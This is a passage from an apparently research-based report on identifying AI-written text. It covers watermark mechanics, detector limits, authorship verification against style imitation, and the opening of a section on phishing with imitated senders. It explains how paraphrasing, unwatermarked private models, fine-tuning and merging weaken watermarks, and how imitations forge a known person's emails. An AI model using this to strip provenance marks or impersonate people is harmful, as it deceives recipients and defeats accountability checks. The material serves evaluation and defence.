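A "human" verdict means only that the detector found too few signs of machine writing. How reassuring that is depends on the kind of AI text at issue. Of the 1,000 submissions, 100 (10%) are AI-written. If these are prompted imitations and the detector misses 10 of them, only about 1% of the submissions that pass are AI-written. If they come from fine-tuned models and the detector misses 97, the share is 9.8%, so the institution has learned almost nothing from the test.

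Institutions can't easily find out which situation they are in. They can test a detector on old essays to see how often it flags human writing, but as noted in the admissions study, nobody knows which recent applicants used AI, so nobody can measure how often it misses AI writing.

A second detector's agreement adds less evidence when a text passes than when it is flagged. The detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tended to miss the same AI texts, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 in two collections. Fine-tuning a model on human prose removes signs that many detectors rely on, so their misses may overlap even more on text that imitates one author.

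## Whether watermarks survive personalization

Whether a watermark survives depends mostly on who controls sampling, the step in which software draws each token from the model's probabilities. If a provider adds the watermark at that step, text that imitates someone's style should keep most of it, even when the text evades a detector such as Pangram. Rewriting the text with a model that does not add a watermark weakens the original one, and a privately run model may never add one. No published experiment seems to have measured a watermark on text imitating a particular person, so these conclusions are inferred from how watermarks work and from tests on ordinary text.

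### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that many later watermarks build on. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It turns the previous token into a number and uses that number to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
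3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by *e*^δ.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can rebuild them from the text alone and count the green tokens, without running the model. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use green tokens about a share γ of the time. The test statistic is

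z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1−γ)*T*),

where *g* is the number of green tokens and *T* the number of tokens in total. In a text of 400 tokens with γ = 1/2, we expect 200 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If the text has 260, z is 6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. Suppose someone rewrites the text and only a third of the excess survives. The count falls to 220 and z to 2, which is below the threshold and which about one unmarked text in 44 would reach by luck.

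A longer text can make up for a weaker watermark, but it has to be much longer. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the original text, about 180 tokens are enough to reach a z of 4. At 55%, as in the rewrite, it takes 1,600. Very short texts can't reach the threshold at all. With 15 tokens, about the length of the quoted part of Jeff's loan request, z is only 3.9 even if every token is green.

In one experiment, the small model OPT-1.3B continued news articles for 200 tokens with δ = 2. On average, about 160 of the tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and it is low when one token is nearly certain. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, a δ of 2 raises the chance of a green word from 50% to 88%. If one word has a probability of 98% and the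 other 2%, the chance of a green word is only 56%, averaged over whether the likely or the unlikely word is green. Passages that the model had memorized from human writing were typical failures, because the next word was usually almost certain.

This kind of test has an important advantage over a detector. Because the lists are random, a person who naturally writes like an assistant is no more likely than anyone else to use green words. The main exception is repetition. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article gains a green token each time it repeats the name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

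### Tournament sampling

A green list makes some words more common than they would otherwise be, which can lower the quality of the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that can avoid this. The software makes a seed from a secret key and the last few tokens, four in the paper's experiments. The seed gives every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, pairs them up, and keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair, breaking ties at random. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until one token remains.

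Suppose the only options after "Can you lend me the" are "money", with probability 0.6, and "cash", with probability 0.4, and the tournament has one round. If only "money" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "cash", so its probability rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If only "cash" scores 1, "money" wins only when both candidates are "money", so its probability falls to 0.6² = 0.36. If the scores are equal, the probability of "money" stays at 0.6. These cases average to 0.6, so over many seeds the model uses "money" as often as it would without a watermark.

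The chosen words still have unusually high scores, and a detector with the key can measure this. Two identical candidates have an average score of 1/2, while the better of two different candidates averages 3/4. For one round, the average score of the chosen token is therefore

1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4,

where *C* is the chance that two draws from the model give the same token. In the example, *C* is 0.52 and the average is 0.62. If the model were certain of the next word, *C* would be 1 and the average 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per token, but each round uses up some of the entropy, so the later ones add less.

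To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and compared ratings for about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

### Imitation on a watermarked model

Putting Jeff's emails in a prompt changes the model's probabilities before the tournament begins. "Broke my phone" becomes a more likely opening, and the software then picks among the likely words as before. The watermark only needs there to be more than one likely word, whichever words those are.

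Imitating a style can still change how much choice there is between phrasings. The table applies the one-round formula to the earlier example, in which an author and an assistant choose among three phrasings, and to an invented case in which the style almost completely determines the phrasing.

| Chances of the three phrasings | Average score above 0.5 | Text needed, compared with the assistant |
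|---|---|---|
| Assistant: 78%, 20%, 2% | 0.088 | 1 |
| Varied author: 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.135 | 0.4 |
| Rigid style: 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.024 | 13 |

Faithfully imitating a varied writer could make the watermark easier to find, while imitating a writer of formulaic messages would make it harder. If Jeff always ends with "Best, Jeff", those tokens carry no evidence of the watermark. It is an open question which effect is larger for real authors, and the answer probably varies a lot between them.

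The closest evidence on tightly constrained text comes from tasks such as translation, where the meaning is fixed. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that token-by-token watermarks became much harder to detect as output quality rose. Acceptable translations can still vary widely in style and syntax. Style-transfer rewriting restricts style as well as meaning, so I expect watermarks to be weakest there. Adding more watermark layers is unlikely to solve this. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that each layer leaves less entropy for the next in watermarks designed to preserve the model's average probabilities.

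Copied phrases could also weaken a watermark. SynthID-Text can leave a token unwatermarked when the few tokens before it have already appeared in the response, because repeating the same bias can lower text quality. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), a small change to the software made it also treat phrases in the prompt as already used. When a model then copied a phrase from the prompt, the next word carried no watermark. With this change, an imitation that reuses stock phrases from the writing samples would have gaps in its watermark. The gaps would usually be small if imitations copy as little as most of Ameen and colleagues' did.

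Author-specific fine-tuning doesn't remove this kind of watermark either, as long as the provider still runs the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on novelists' books, but OpenAI keeps the weights and so controls the sampling. A watermark could in principle identify the texts that Pangram almost always missed. In practice, OpenAI watermarks text from its programming interface (API) only if the customer turns the feature on, and someone who wants to hide the use of AI would leave it off.

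### Rewriting watermarked text

Rewriting weakens a watermark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. With a context of four tokens, a token keeps its score only if it and the previous four all survive. If a rewriter replaces one token in five at random, about a third of tokens (0.8⁵) keep their scores, which is why z fell from 6 to 2 in the first example. With a context of one token, 64% would keep their scores and z would be 3.8.

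Real rewriting is less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, so an editor who reworks one paragraph and leaves the next alone preserves more of the watermark than it implies. Long texts can also lose much of the evidence and remain detectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. The altered text still has a z-score of 6.3.

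The most useful recent measurements come from *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026), which studied mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The researchers trained three experts to favor a secret green list, so the watermark was in the weights instead of the sampling software. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, paraphrase each text. The table shows the share of watermarked texts, each up to 300 tokens long, that they detected with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

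| Treatment | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Paraphrase by an unmarked model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark. The paraphrases kept a good part of the original content. Their similarity to the originals averaged 0.63, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1.

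These percentages may not carry over to SynthID-Text. Te Lintelo and colleagues' detector has to run the text through the model again and check which experts it activates to find the tokens that matter. A paraphrase changes which experts are activated as well as the words. The paraphraser also wasn't imitating a particular author. Style-transfer rewriting would probably remove more of the watermark because it usually changes the text more, as Rivera Soto and colleagues' rewriter did.

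A model that rewrites text can also add its own watermark. If Claude rewrites a draft by Gemini, Claude's watermark should be detectable with Anthropic's key, but little of Gemini's may still be detectable with Google's. A match identifies a system that handled the text, but that system may only have rewritten it.

### Human writing that a model edited

An assistant that edits a person's writing can also leave a watermark in it. Suppose Jeff writes an email of 400 tokens and asks an assistant to improve it. Half of Jeff's own tokens are green, compared with 65% of the tokens the assistant chooses. If the assistant changes 40 tokens, the email gains six green tokens and z is 0.6. The assistant would have to choose about 270 of the 400 tokens, or two-thirds, for z to reach 4.

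In a 4,000-token report, the assistant would need to choose only about 840 tokens (21%) for the watermark to be detected. The same light editing can therefore go unnoticed in an email but trigger a match in a long report. Readers can't infer from the result what share of the text came from the model or who had the ideas.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives a similar account. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for the test to detect it. After heavier editing, the test can't distinguish text that Claude reworked from text that Claude wrote. Translations carry the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it would therefore get the same test result as one who asked Claude to write the whole essay.

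### Watermarks in open models

Anyone who downloads a model can run it with ordinary sampling software that adds no watermark. Researchers have responded by building watermarks into the weights, usually by training one model on another's watermarked output. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) sets out a durability requirement: the watermark should survive the usual ways of modifying an open model, which include fine-tuning on a particular author's writing.

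There is reason to expect personalization to weaken a watermark. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, further trained a watermarked copy of Llama-3-8B on ordinary text, and the watermark became very hard to detect. When they trained it on watermarked text instead, the watermark lasted. A novelist's books and Jeff's emails are ordinary text, because the novelist and Jeff chose their words without knowing any green list. Training on each red word in them slightly weakens the model's preference for green words.

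Xue and colleagues then developed a sturdier watermark, OpenMark. They trained the model and the watermark's pattern together so that the model could learn the pattern well. They also trained the watermark to withstand the kind of weight change that would otherwise erase it. The table compares their results after further training with those of te Lintelo and colleagues.

| Watermark in the weights | Further training | False-positive rate | Watermarked texts detected |
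|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark | 300 steps | 5% | 70% |
| OpenMark | 1,500 steps | 5% | 37% |
| Best older method tested against OpenMark | 1,500 steps | 5% | 23% |
| Three secret experts | 1,000 steps | 1% | 60–66% |
| Green list spread over all the weights | 1,000 steps | 1% | 17–19% |

The table shows that these watermarks fade gradually and that the newer ones last longer than the older ones. It doesn't establish which method is best, because the two studies used different models and training data.

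Neither study reports fine-tuning on one author, and fine-tuning on a small email archive might weaken the watermark less than the fine-tuning in these tests. If each training step uses eight texts, 1,000 steps cover 8,000 texts, whereas one pass through 75 emails takes about ten steps. Several passes would still be a short training run. But generated emails may be too short for reliable detection, since te Lintelo and colleagues could detect only about half of their 100-token watermarked texts. Training on an author's complete works would take many more steps, though the generated stories or chapters would also be longer, which should make the watermark easier to detect.

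This approach also requires more care with false positives. The secret experts make words on one fixed green list more likely, so a human text whose subject requires many of those words can score high. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore set their threshold using four kinds of unmarked text. If they had used only the original model's output, the test would have flagged 4.7% of human texts for OLMoE.

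Merging, or averaging the weights of two models, can also weaken a watermark. After merging models in equal parts, Xue and colleagues still detected 57% of OpenMark's texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with at most 34% for older methods. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats merging with the model's own unmarked version as close to the worst case. A developer can make such a merge harder by never releasing the unmarked version, which is an assumption behind both OpenMark and the secret experts.

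The forger could avoid even a very durable watermark by using a different model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced Jeff's loan request, is already on many private computers, and its developer can't add a watermark to those copies.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). The other two companies followed in 2026, the same year a European legal duty to mark AI text took effect on August 2, with a grace period until December 2 for older systems (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

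Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, first in models released on or after August 2 and now in many older ones too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models and says that the watermark applies worldwide, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes certain sampling settings. The watermark contains no information about the user.

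OpenAI announced a method called textGrain on October 5. It applies to ChatGPT in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can turn it on. As OpenAI describes it, the software makes several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average to the original, and the secret key selects one. If "money" has a probability of 0.6, for example, the key might select a version with 0.8 or one with 0.4, each half the time. The model then makes a fresh random choice using the selected probabilities. OpenAI says this gives it more control than SynthID-Text over the balance between a detectable watermark and varied answers to the same prompt.

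OpenAI tested watermark detection with 500 prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rates ranged from 42.2% (Romanian) to 69.0% (Spanish). OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages below 60%, which raised their rates. English is one of the 24 languages, so at the initial strength at least 31% of unedited, watermarked English texts went undetected. Pangram missed far fewer in the study by Desai and colleagues.

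If 100 of 1,000 submissions were watermarked ChatGPT texts, then at the Spanish rate the test would find 69 of them and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so 88% of its flags would be right. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

Watermarks mostly can't be relied on to identify short messages. The European code of practice that the companies signed doesn't require a watermark in outputs of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Jeff's loan request is short enough that it would be exempt even if ChatGPT had written it.

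Few people can run Anthropic's or OpenAI's watermark test. Anthropic offers detection in a private preview to organizations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions that study the technology, and currently excludes other uses. An organization with access to both tests still couldn't identify text from Gemini or an unmarked model, because each company's key detects only that company's watermark.

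*Watermarks Without Verification* also collects users' objections to Anthropic's watermark. Some complained that it is too easy to remove to be useful, and others that nobody can escape it. Each complaint can be true of some texts. A detector will probably miss the watermark in a paragraph that another model has reworded, but will probably find it in a long report pasted straight from Claude.

The SynthID-Text paper identifies a more serious weakness, which is that outsiders may learn enough about a company's watermark to imitate it. They could then add it to text that the company's model did not generate. If such forgeries became practical, a match would be weaker evidence against an accused writer.

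### Checking a watermark without the key

Outsiders can't yet confirm that a provider's watermark works, or even that it is present. In September 2026, Desyatirikov used a published test to look for a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1. The test has a model repeat a short sequence and then choose one of four words, many times over. If the model is watermarked, the word it chooses most often should change with the preceding tokens in a consistent way. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the test and found no sign of a watermark, although Anthropic had said that the model was watermarked.

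A redesigned test had the models write 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, followed by the name of a fruit. Fable's preference for one fruit varied by 0.57 across the final digits, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more than others, which made the result "inconclusive" under a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked Qwen model also varied about as much as Fable, so variation of that size doesn't prove that a watermark is present.

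After Anthropic added watermarks to the two comparison models, one of them showed a shift as large as Fable's, in the same pattern and without any refusals. This is the best evidence, and it makes a watermark the most likely explanation for Fable's shift, though Desyatirikov does not rule out others.

Until outside tests improve, only the companies and the organizations they give access to can measure how well these watermarks survive style imitation. A simple experiment would be to repeat Epoch AI's comparison with a watermark test in place of the three detectors.

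## Comparing a text with the author's known writing

Authorship verification can expose an imitation that a detector has passed as human, because verification compares the text with one person's writing instead of with human writing in general. In a forensic test of GPT-4o, established verification methods rejected most imitations the model wrote from samples of the author's writing in its prompt. In another study, a program accepted nearly all the imitated emails and news articles it judged, probably because they shared their content with the author's originals. Imitations from models fine-tuned on the target author's writing would probably pass more often, but nobody appears to have tested verification on them.

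Detection and verification can disagree in either direction. If a colleague forged an email from Jeff by hand, a good detector would correctly classify it as human-written, but a verification method with enough text should show that it doesn't match Jeff's real emails. If Jeff had an AI assistant write an email in his style, it might match his real emails and still be easy to detect as machine-written.

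### How the methods compare texts

Two emails about the same gas contract share many words even if different people wrote them, so several methods hide the subject matter before comparing texts. Software replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, and keeps punctuation and function words such as "of" and "the". For example, "Can you lend me the money" becomes something like "can you VERB me the NOUN".

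A recent method called LambdaG trains a small model of grammar on an author's masked texts. The model estimates how likely each function word, label or punctuation mark is after the few that precede it. Other models, trained on other people's writing, serve as a reference. The score is

λ = log P(text | author's grammar) − average log P(text | other people's grammar).

Suppose Jeff starts 20% of his sentences with a verb and other people start 5% of theirs that way. Each sentence that starts with a verb adds log(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4, to the score, and each other sentence subtracts about 0.17.

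Word order matters in this comparison as well as word frequency. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe how Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists saw that his semicolons had a different role in the sentence from hers, which a count would have missed.

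Impostor methods add texts by other people, the impostors, and test whether the questioned text is closer to the author's known writing than to theirs. The version that Zeng and Nini used favors impostors who write much like the author. In each of 25 rounds, it draws a random set of features and impostors and records where the author ranks. If the author comes first in nearly every round, the match is unlikely to depend on one shared quirk.

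LUAR and STAR are neural networks that produce style embeddings, which are similar for texts by the same person. They usually need no masking, but an examiner can't identify which features of the text, such as its punctuation, led to the result.

### Stating the strength of the evidence

A score of 0.7 from one of these methods means little by itself. Forensic scientists convert it into a likelihood ratio:

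LR = P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors).

To estimate the two probabilities, analysts run the method on many pairs of texts whose authors they know. If 8% of same-author pairs and 0.4% of different-author pairs score about 0.7, the ratio is 20. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the evidence favors the same author, negative when it favors different authors, and near zero when it favors neither.

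The ratio multiplies the odds from all the other evidence, as a detector's catch rate divided by its false-positive rate does when it flags a text. If Jeff is one of ten colleagues equally likely to have sent an email, the odds that he sent it are 1 to 9. A ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%.

The answer also depends on who the "different authors" are. A ratio of 20 calculated from pairs of human texts compares Jeff only with other people. A program that imitates Jeff may score 0.7 far more often than other people do.

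### GPT-4o against six methods

Zeng and Nini tested imitations in three collections: emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60. They used some of these writers only to set up the methods. For each collection, GPT-4o rewrote a single text by one person in the styles of the others, using samples of their writing. The four prompting conditions ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model voted on several plans and drafts. Greetings, sign-offs and signatures had been removed from the emails, so imitating those wouldn't have helped.

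The average log-likelihood ratios were almost all negative, so the methods generally rejected the imitations. Rejection was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails. STAR rejected the imitations most strongly, while the ratios from AdHominem, an older neural method, were often close to zero. Elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple request. These averages can hide individual successes, however. LambdaG and the impostor method rejected slightly fewer imitations than they did genuine texts by other people.

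LUAR and STAR did the opposite and rejected imitations more reliably than other people's genuine texts. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for genuine emails by the wrong person, so it can have rejected at most 59% of the genuine ones. Since LUAR so often failed to distinguish between Enron employees, it probably rejected GPT-4o's emails mainly for some reason other than not sounding like the right employee.

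Zeng and Nini attribute this to the wording of the imitations, which was more varied than that of real individuals. They used three measures of variety, including the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In every collection, all three were higher for the imitations than for the target authors' own texts. People repeat favorite phrases, and a method that counts shared sequences of characters will find fewer matches in a text with more varied wording. This is compatible with the sameness of assistants' prose, since a model can avoid repetition within a text and still write every text in much the same way.

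Amazon product reviews offer some support. Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each of 100 people with three more by the same person, and found 58 sentences that recurred word for word. Imitations by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 1 to 17 sentences from the sample reviews, depending on the model and prompt. There was a third less generated text than human text, which explains some, but not most, of the difference. DeepSeek 3.2 repeated 34 to 47 sentences, which is about the human rate.

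### Whether verification methods are detecting AI

Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR partly work as AI detectors. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) cites other work in which style features learned from human authors also separated machine text from human text. If LUAR and STAR do work this way, the rejections are weaker evidence of how well a model has captured someone's style, and they may stop once a model no longer writes like an assistant.

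*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) measured both effects. Qwen 3 32B wrote posts in the styles of 50 bloggers, using samples of each blogger's writing, a description of the style, or the samples plus contrasting ones by other people. The table shows the average LUAR similarity between sets of five posts.

| Texts compared | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| Two sets by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Sets by two different bloggers | 0.626 |
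| Imitations and their target | 0.494–0.508 |
| Ordinary AI posts and the same blogger | 0.484 |

The imitations were less similar to their target's writing than two randomly chosen bloggers' writing was to each other. Personalization raised the imitations' similarity by at most 0.024, and the gap between them and the random pairs of bloggers was about five times as large. Here LUAR evidently measured mostly the difference between Qwen's writing and people's.

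In a workshop version of the study, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), Sawant argues that LUAR does more than detect AI text. Among the generated posts, it identified the target blogger with an AUROC of 0.918. But all the methods worked from the same summaries of each blogger's posts, so shared topics may account for part of that result. When LUAR compared the generated posts with real ones, the AUROC for identifying the right blogger was only 0.632, so the blogger's style was detectable but much weaker than the model's.

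### Why two studies disagree about email

Wang and colleagues got a very different result for email in *Catch Me If You Can?*, which covered more than 400 everyday writers and over 40,000 generated texts per model. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked for a new version of that text. One program then judged whether the new version and the original had the same author. Another picked the five most likely authors from a list of 50 to 150. The table gives the range across the four models that they also tested without samples.

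| Kind of writing | Accepted as the writer's, no samples | Accepted, five samples | Writer in top five, no samples | Writer in top five, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% |
| Online forums | 49–57% | 56–66% | 19% | 26–36% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate people better in structured writing, such as news and email, than in casual writing. But the acceptance rates are a poor measure of imitation. In the columns without samples, the program accepted about 85% of the emails written by a model that had never seen the person's own emails, so copying the person's style can't be the reason it accepted them.

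The new version and the original did share their content. Two real emails by different people seldom report the same events, so a program trained on real emails could easily learn to treat shared content as a sign of shared authorship. Zeng and Nini avoided this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite a text by somebody else and masking the subject matter in three of their six methods. Their result is therefore better evidence of whether an imitation of someone's email style would pass a forensic comparison.

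The models did learn something from the email samples, however. With samples, the real writer was among the top five guesses for about 60% of the generated emails, roughly double the share without them. For real emails, the share was 80%. Both studies also suggest that the authorship of emails is harder to verify than that of tweets or blogs. Business email follows conventions that leave less room for personal habits, which may explain why LUAR had difficulty telling Enron employees apart.

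This study also shows that verification and detection can give very different results. The verification program accepted 95% of GPT-4o's imitated news articles as the journalist's own work, while GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand as human-written.

### Newer models and shorter texts

Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models than GPT-4o, and most did no better. They set a threshold on LUAR's scores that best separated same-author from different-author reviews. None of the imitations by GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 passed it, and only 1.5% of those by Grok 4.1 Fast and 2.5% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 did.

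Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. It reused about 700 sentences word for word with each of two prompts, one of which included an instruction not to copy. A forger may not care whether an email passes through imitation or copying, but anyone with the original messages can search them for repeated sentences. Gupta and Ishihara recommend adding this check to any measure of style.

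The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of 2,144, and even among them, five of the six models imitated the more consistent ones more easily. How much a reviewer's writing differed from other people's had no clear effect. The steady habits that help an examiner recognize someone's writing therefore also help a model copy it.

Later models may have improved. In the study by Maier and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed most of the gap in stylistic similarity. But that similarity was an average, so a verification method might still reject many of the individual texts.

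Verification also needs a fair amount of text. On real blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, Sawant found that LUAR had an AUROC of 0.76 when it compared one post with another, and 0.96 when it compared five posts with five others. For tweets, Zeng and Nini used 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of questioned writing per person. The quoted part of Jeff's loan request has about 15 tokens, so its likelihood ratio would probably be close to 1 even if Drew had thousands of Jeff's emails to compare it with.

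### Models fine-tuned on the author

Zeng and Nini, Wang and colleagues, and Sawant did not test author-specific fine-tuning. This matters because fine-tuning changes what seems to have made the prompted imitations detectable.

There is also a theoretical concern, because a model trained on someone's writing can be used both to verify authorship and to generate text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, each on one author's work. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by others, and the method confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the 15th *Oz* book, which was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name.

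LambdaG relies on the same principle with a much simpler model. For text from any source, its average score is approximately

*D*(source, other people) − *D*(source, author),

where *D* measures how much more surprising the source's text is to a model of the named writers than to a perfect model of the source. Training on Jeff's emails reduces the second distance. If that distance reached zero, the forgeries would score as well on average as Jeff's real emails. Real training stops short of this, but nobody has measured how far short.

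The existing experiments use attribution, in which a program has to choose an author from a list. In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained copies of Llama-2-7B on ten authors' books. A classifier attributed 88% of the resulting texts to the target author, compared with 69% when the model had only five excerpts in its prompt.

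The classifier's accuracy fell from 88% with the full 80,000 tokens of training text to 44% with 28,000 and 11% with 4,000, which is about chance for ten authors. The smaller sets also meant fewer training steps, so longer training might have helped. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen short emails may not be enough to reproduce someone's style, even if they are enough to fool a reader.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, ran a harder test with 30 literary authors and six classifiers. The classifiers attributed to the target author about 24% of GPT-4's prompted imitations, 53% of those from ordinary fine-tuning and 57% of those from EDITORS, a form of fine-tuning designed to learn style without memorizing content. On real passages by these authors, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 43%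 to 82% and averaged about 62%, so the fine-tuned imitations were attributed to the target author nearly as often as the author's own work.

That comparison probably makes the imitations look more convincing than they are. Four of the six classifiers came from the same method as EDITORS, and the fine-tuned models reused a lot of wording from their training books. Attribution is also easier to fool than verification. An imitation of the novelist Hamlin Garland only has to be closer to Garland than to 29 other writers, whereas a verification method can reject it as too unlike any of them. But prompted imitations have the same advantage in an attribution test and did much worse, so the improvement from fine-tuning is probably real.

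A fairly simple direct test would be to fine-tune a model on each Enron employee's emails and run Zeng and Nini's six methods on the emails it generates. Until someone does this, their finding that verification withstands imitation applies only to imitation by prompting.

### Texts by a person and a model together

Verification assumes that one author wrote the questioned text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied texts written jointly by a person and a language model. They asked 81 people to each complete six writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each person wrote two texts alone. For the other four, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound more like themselves.

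As measured by LUAR, the editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the participants' unassisted writing, and closer to their own writing than to other people's. Some of the changes that helped were typos and unusual punctuation. Yet the edited texts were still much closer to AI prose than to the writer's unassisted texts, and more like other participants' edited drafts than like anything the same person had written alone.

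The size of this gap is uncertain. Each person's unassisted writing consisted of two texts, written for different tasks than the edited ones, which may have made the person's style look less consistent than it is. AI drafts also resemble one another closely, so almost any text that keeps part of a draft will seem close to AI prose. The similarity between each person's two unassisted texts would be a useful benchmark.

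The participants rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. If many people do, examiners will often see texts that a verification method might reject even though the supposed author planned and edited them and sincerely regards them as their own. A rejection would then be weak evidence that someone else sent the message.

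A similar problem arises when a model revises a person's draft. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that language models rewriting personal narratives changed vocabulary and function words the most. Hiding the subject matter wouldn't help, since methods such as LambdaG depend on the function words that the model changes. An examiner could compare each passage separately, but shorter passages give weaker evidence, and editing often mixes the person's words with the model's within a sentence.

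### What a match proves

In the earlier example, 8% of Jeff's genuine emails would get a score of 0.7, but only 0.4% of other people's would. If a model fine-tuned on Jeff's emails got that score 6% of the time, the likelihood ratio would still be 20 for Jeff against another person, but only 1.3 for Jeff against the model. The match would then be good evidence that Jeff wrote the email rather than a colleague typing unaided, but it would barely help distinguish Jeff from a colleague who used the model.

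Jeff may also use a tool that imitates his own style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes one that trains a small add-on to a language model for each user, which turns AI-edited text back into that user's style. If it works well, a match with Jeff's known writing could mean that he wrote the email, that he asked the model for it, or that someone else had access to the model or to enough of his emails to train another. The style would be Jeff's in every case, so telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as records of who used the account.

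The known writing can become unreliable too. Once Jeff uses such a model to write emails every day, a collection of "Jeff's emails" will contain its output, and new text from the model will match the collection partly because the model wrote some of it. An examiner can avoid this by using only emails Jeff wrote before he began using the model, but his own habits may have changed since then.

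## Phishing and impersonation in a known person's style

A fraudster can use a language model to fit a message to its recipient, for instance by mentioning their job or a current project, or to imitate the writing of the supposed sender. Experiments show that fitting a message to its recipient gets more people to click. Imitations have fooled many people who know the person being imitated, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether imitating the sender makes recipients more likely to click or send money.

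Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link, reveal a password or send money. Spear phishing targets a particular person. Jeff's forged loan request imitates a sender Drew knows. A message from an invented conference organizer about Drew's work would be tailored to Drew, but Drew would have no earlier emails from that sender to compare it with.

### Messages fitted to the recipient

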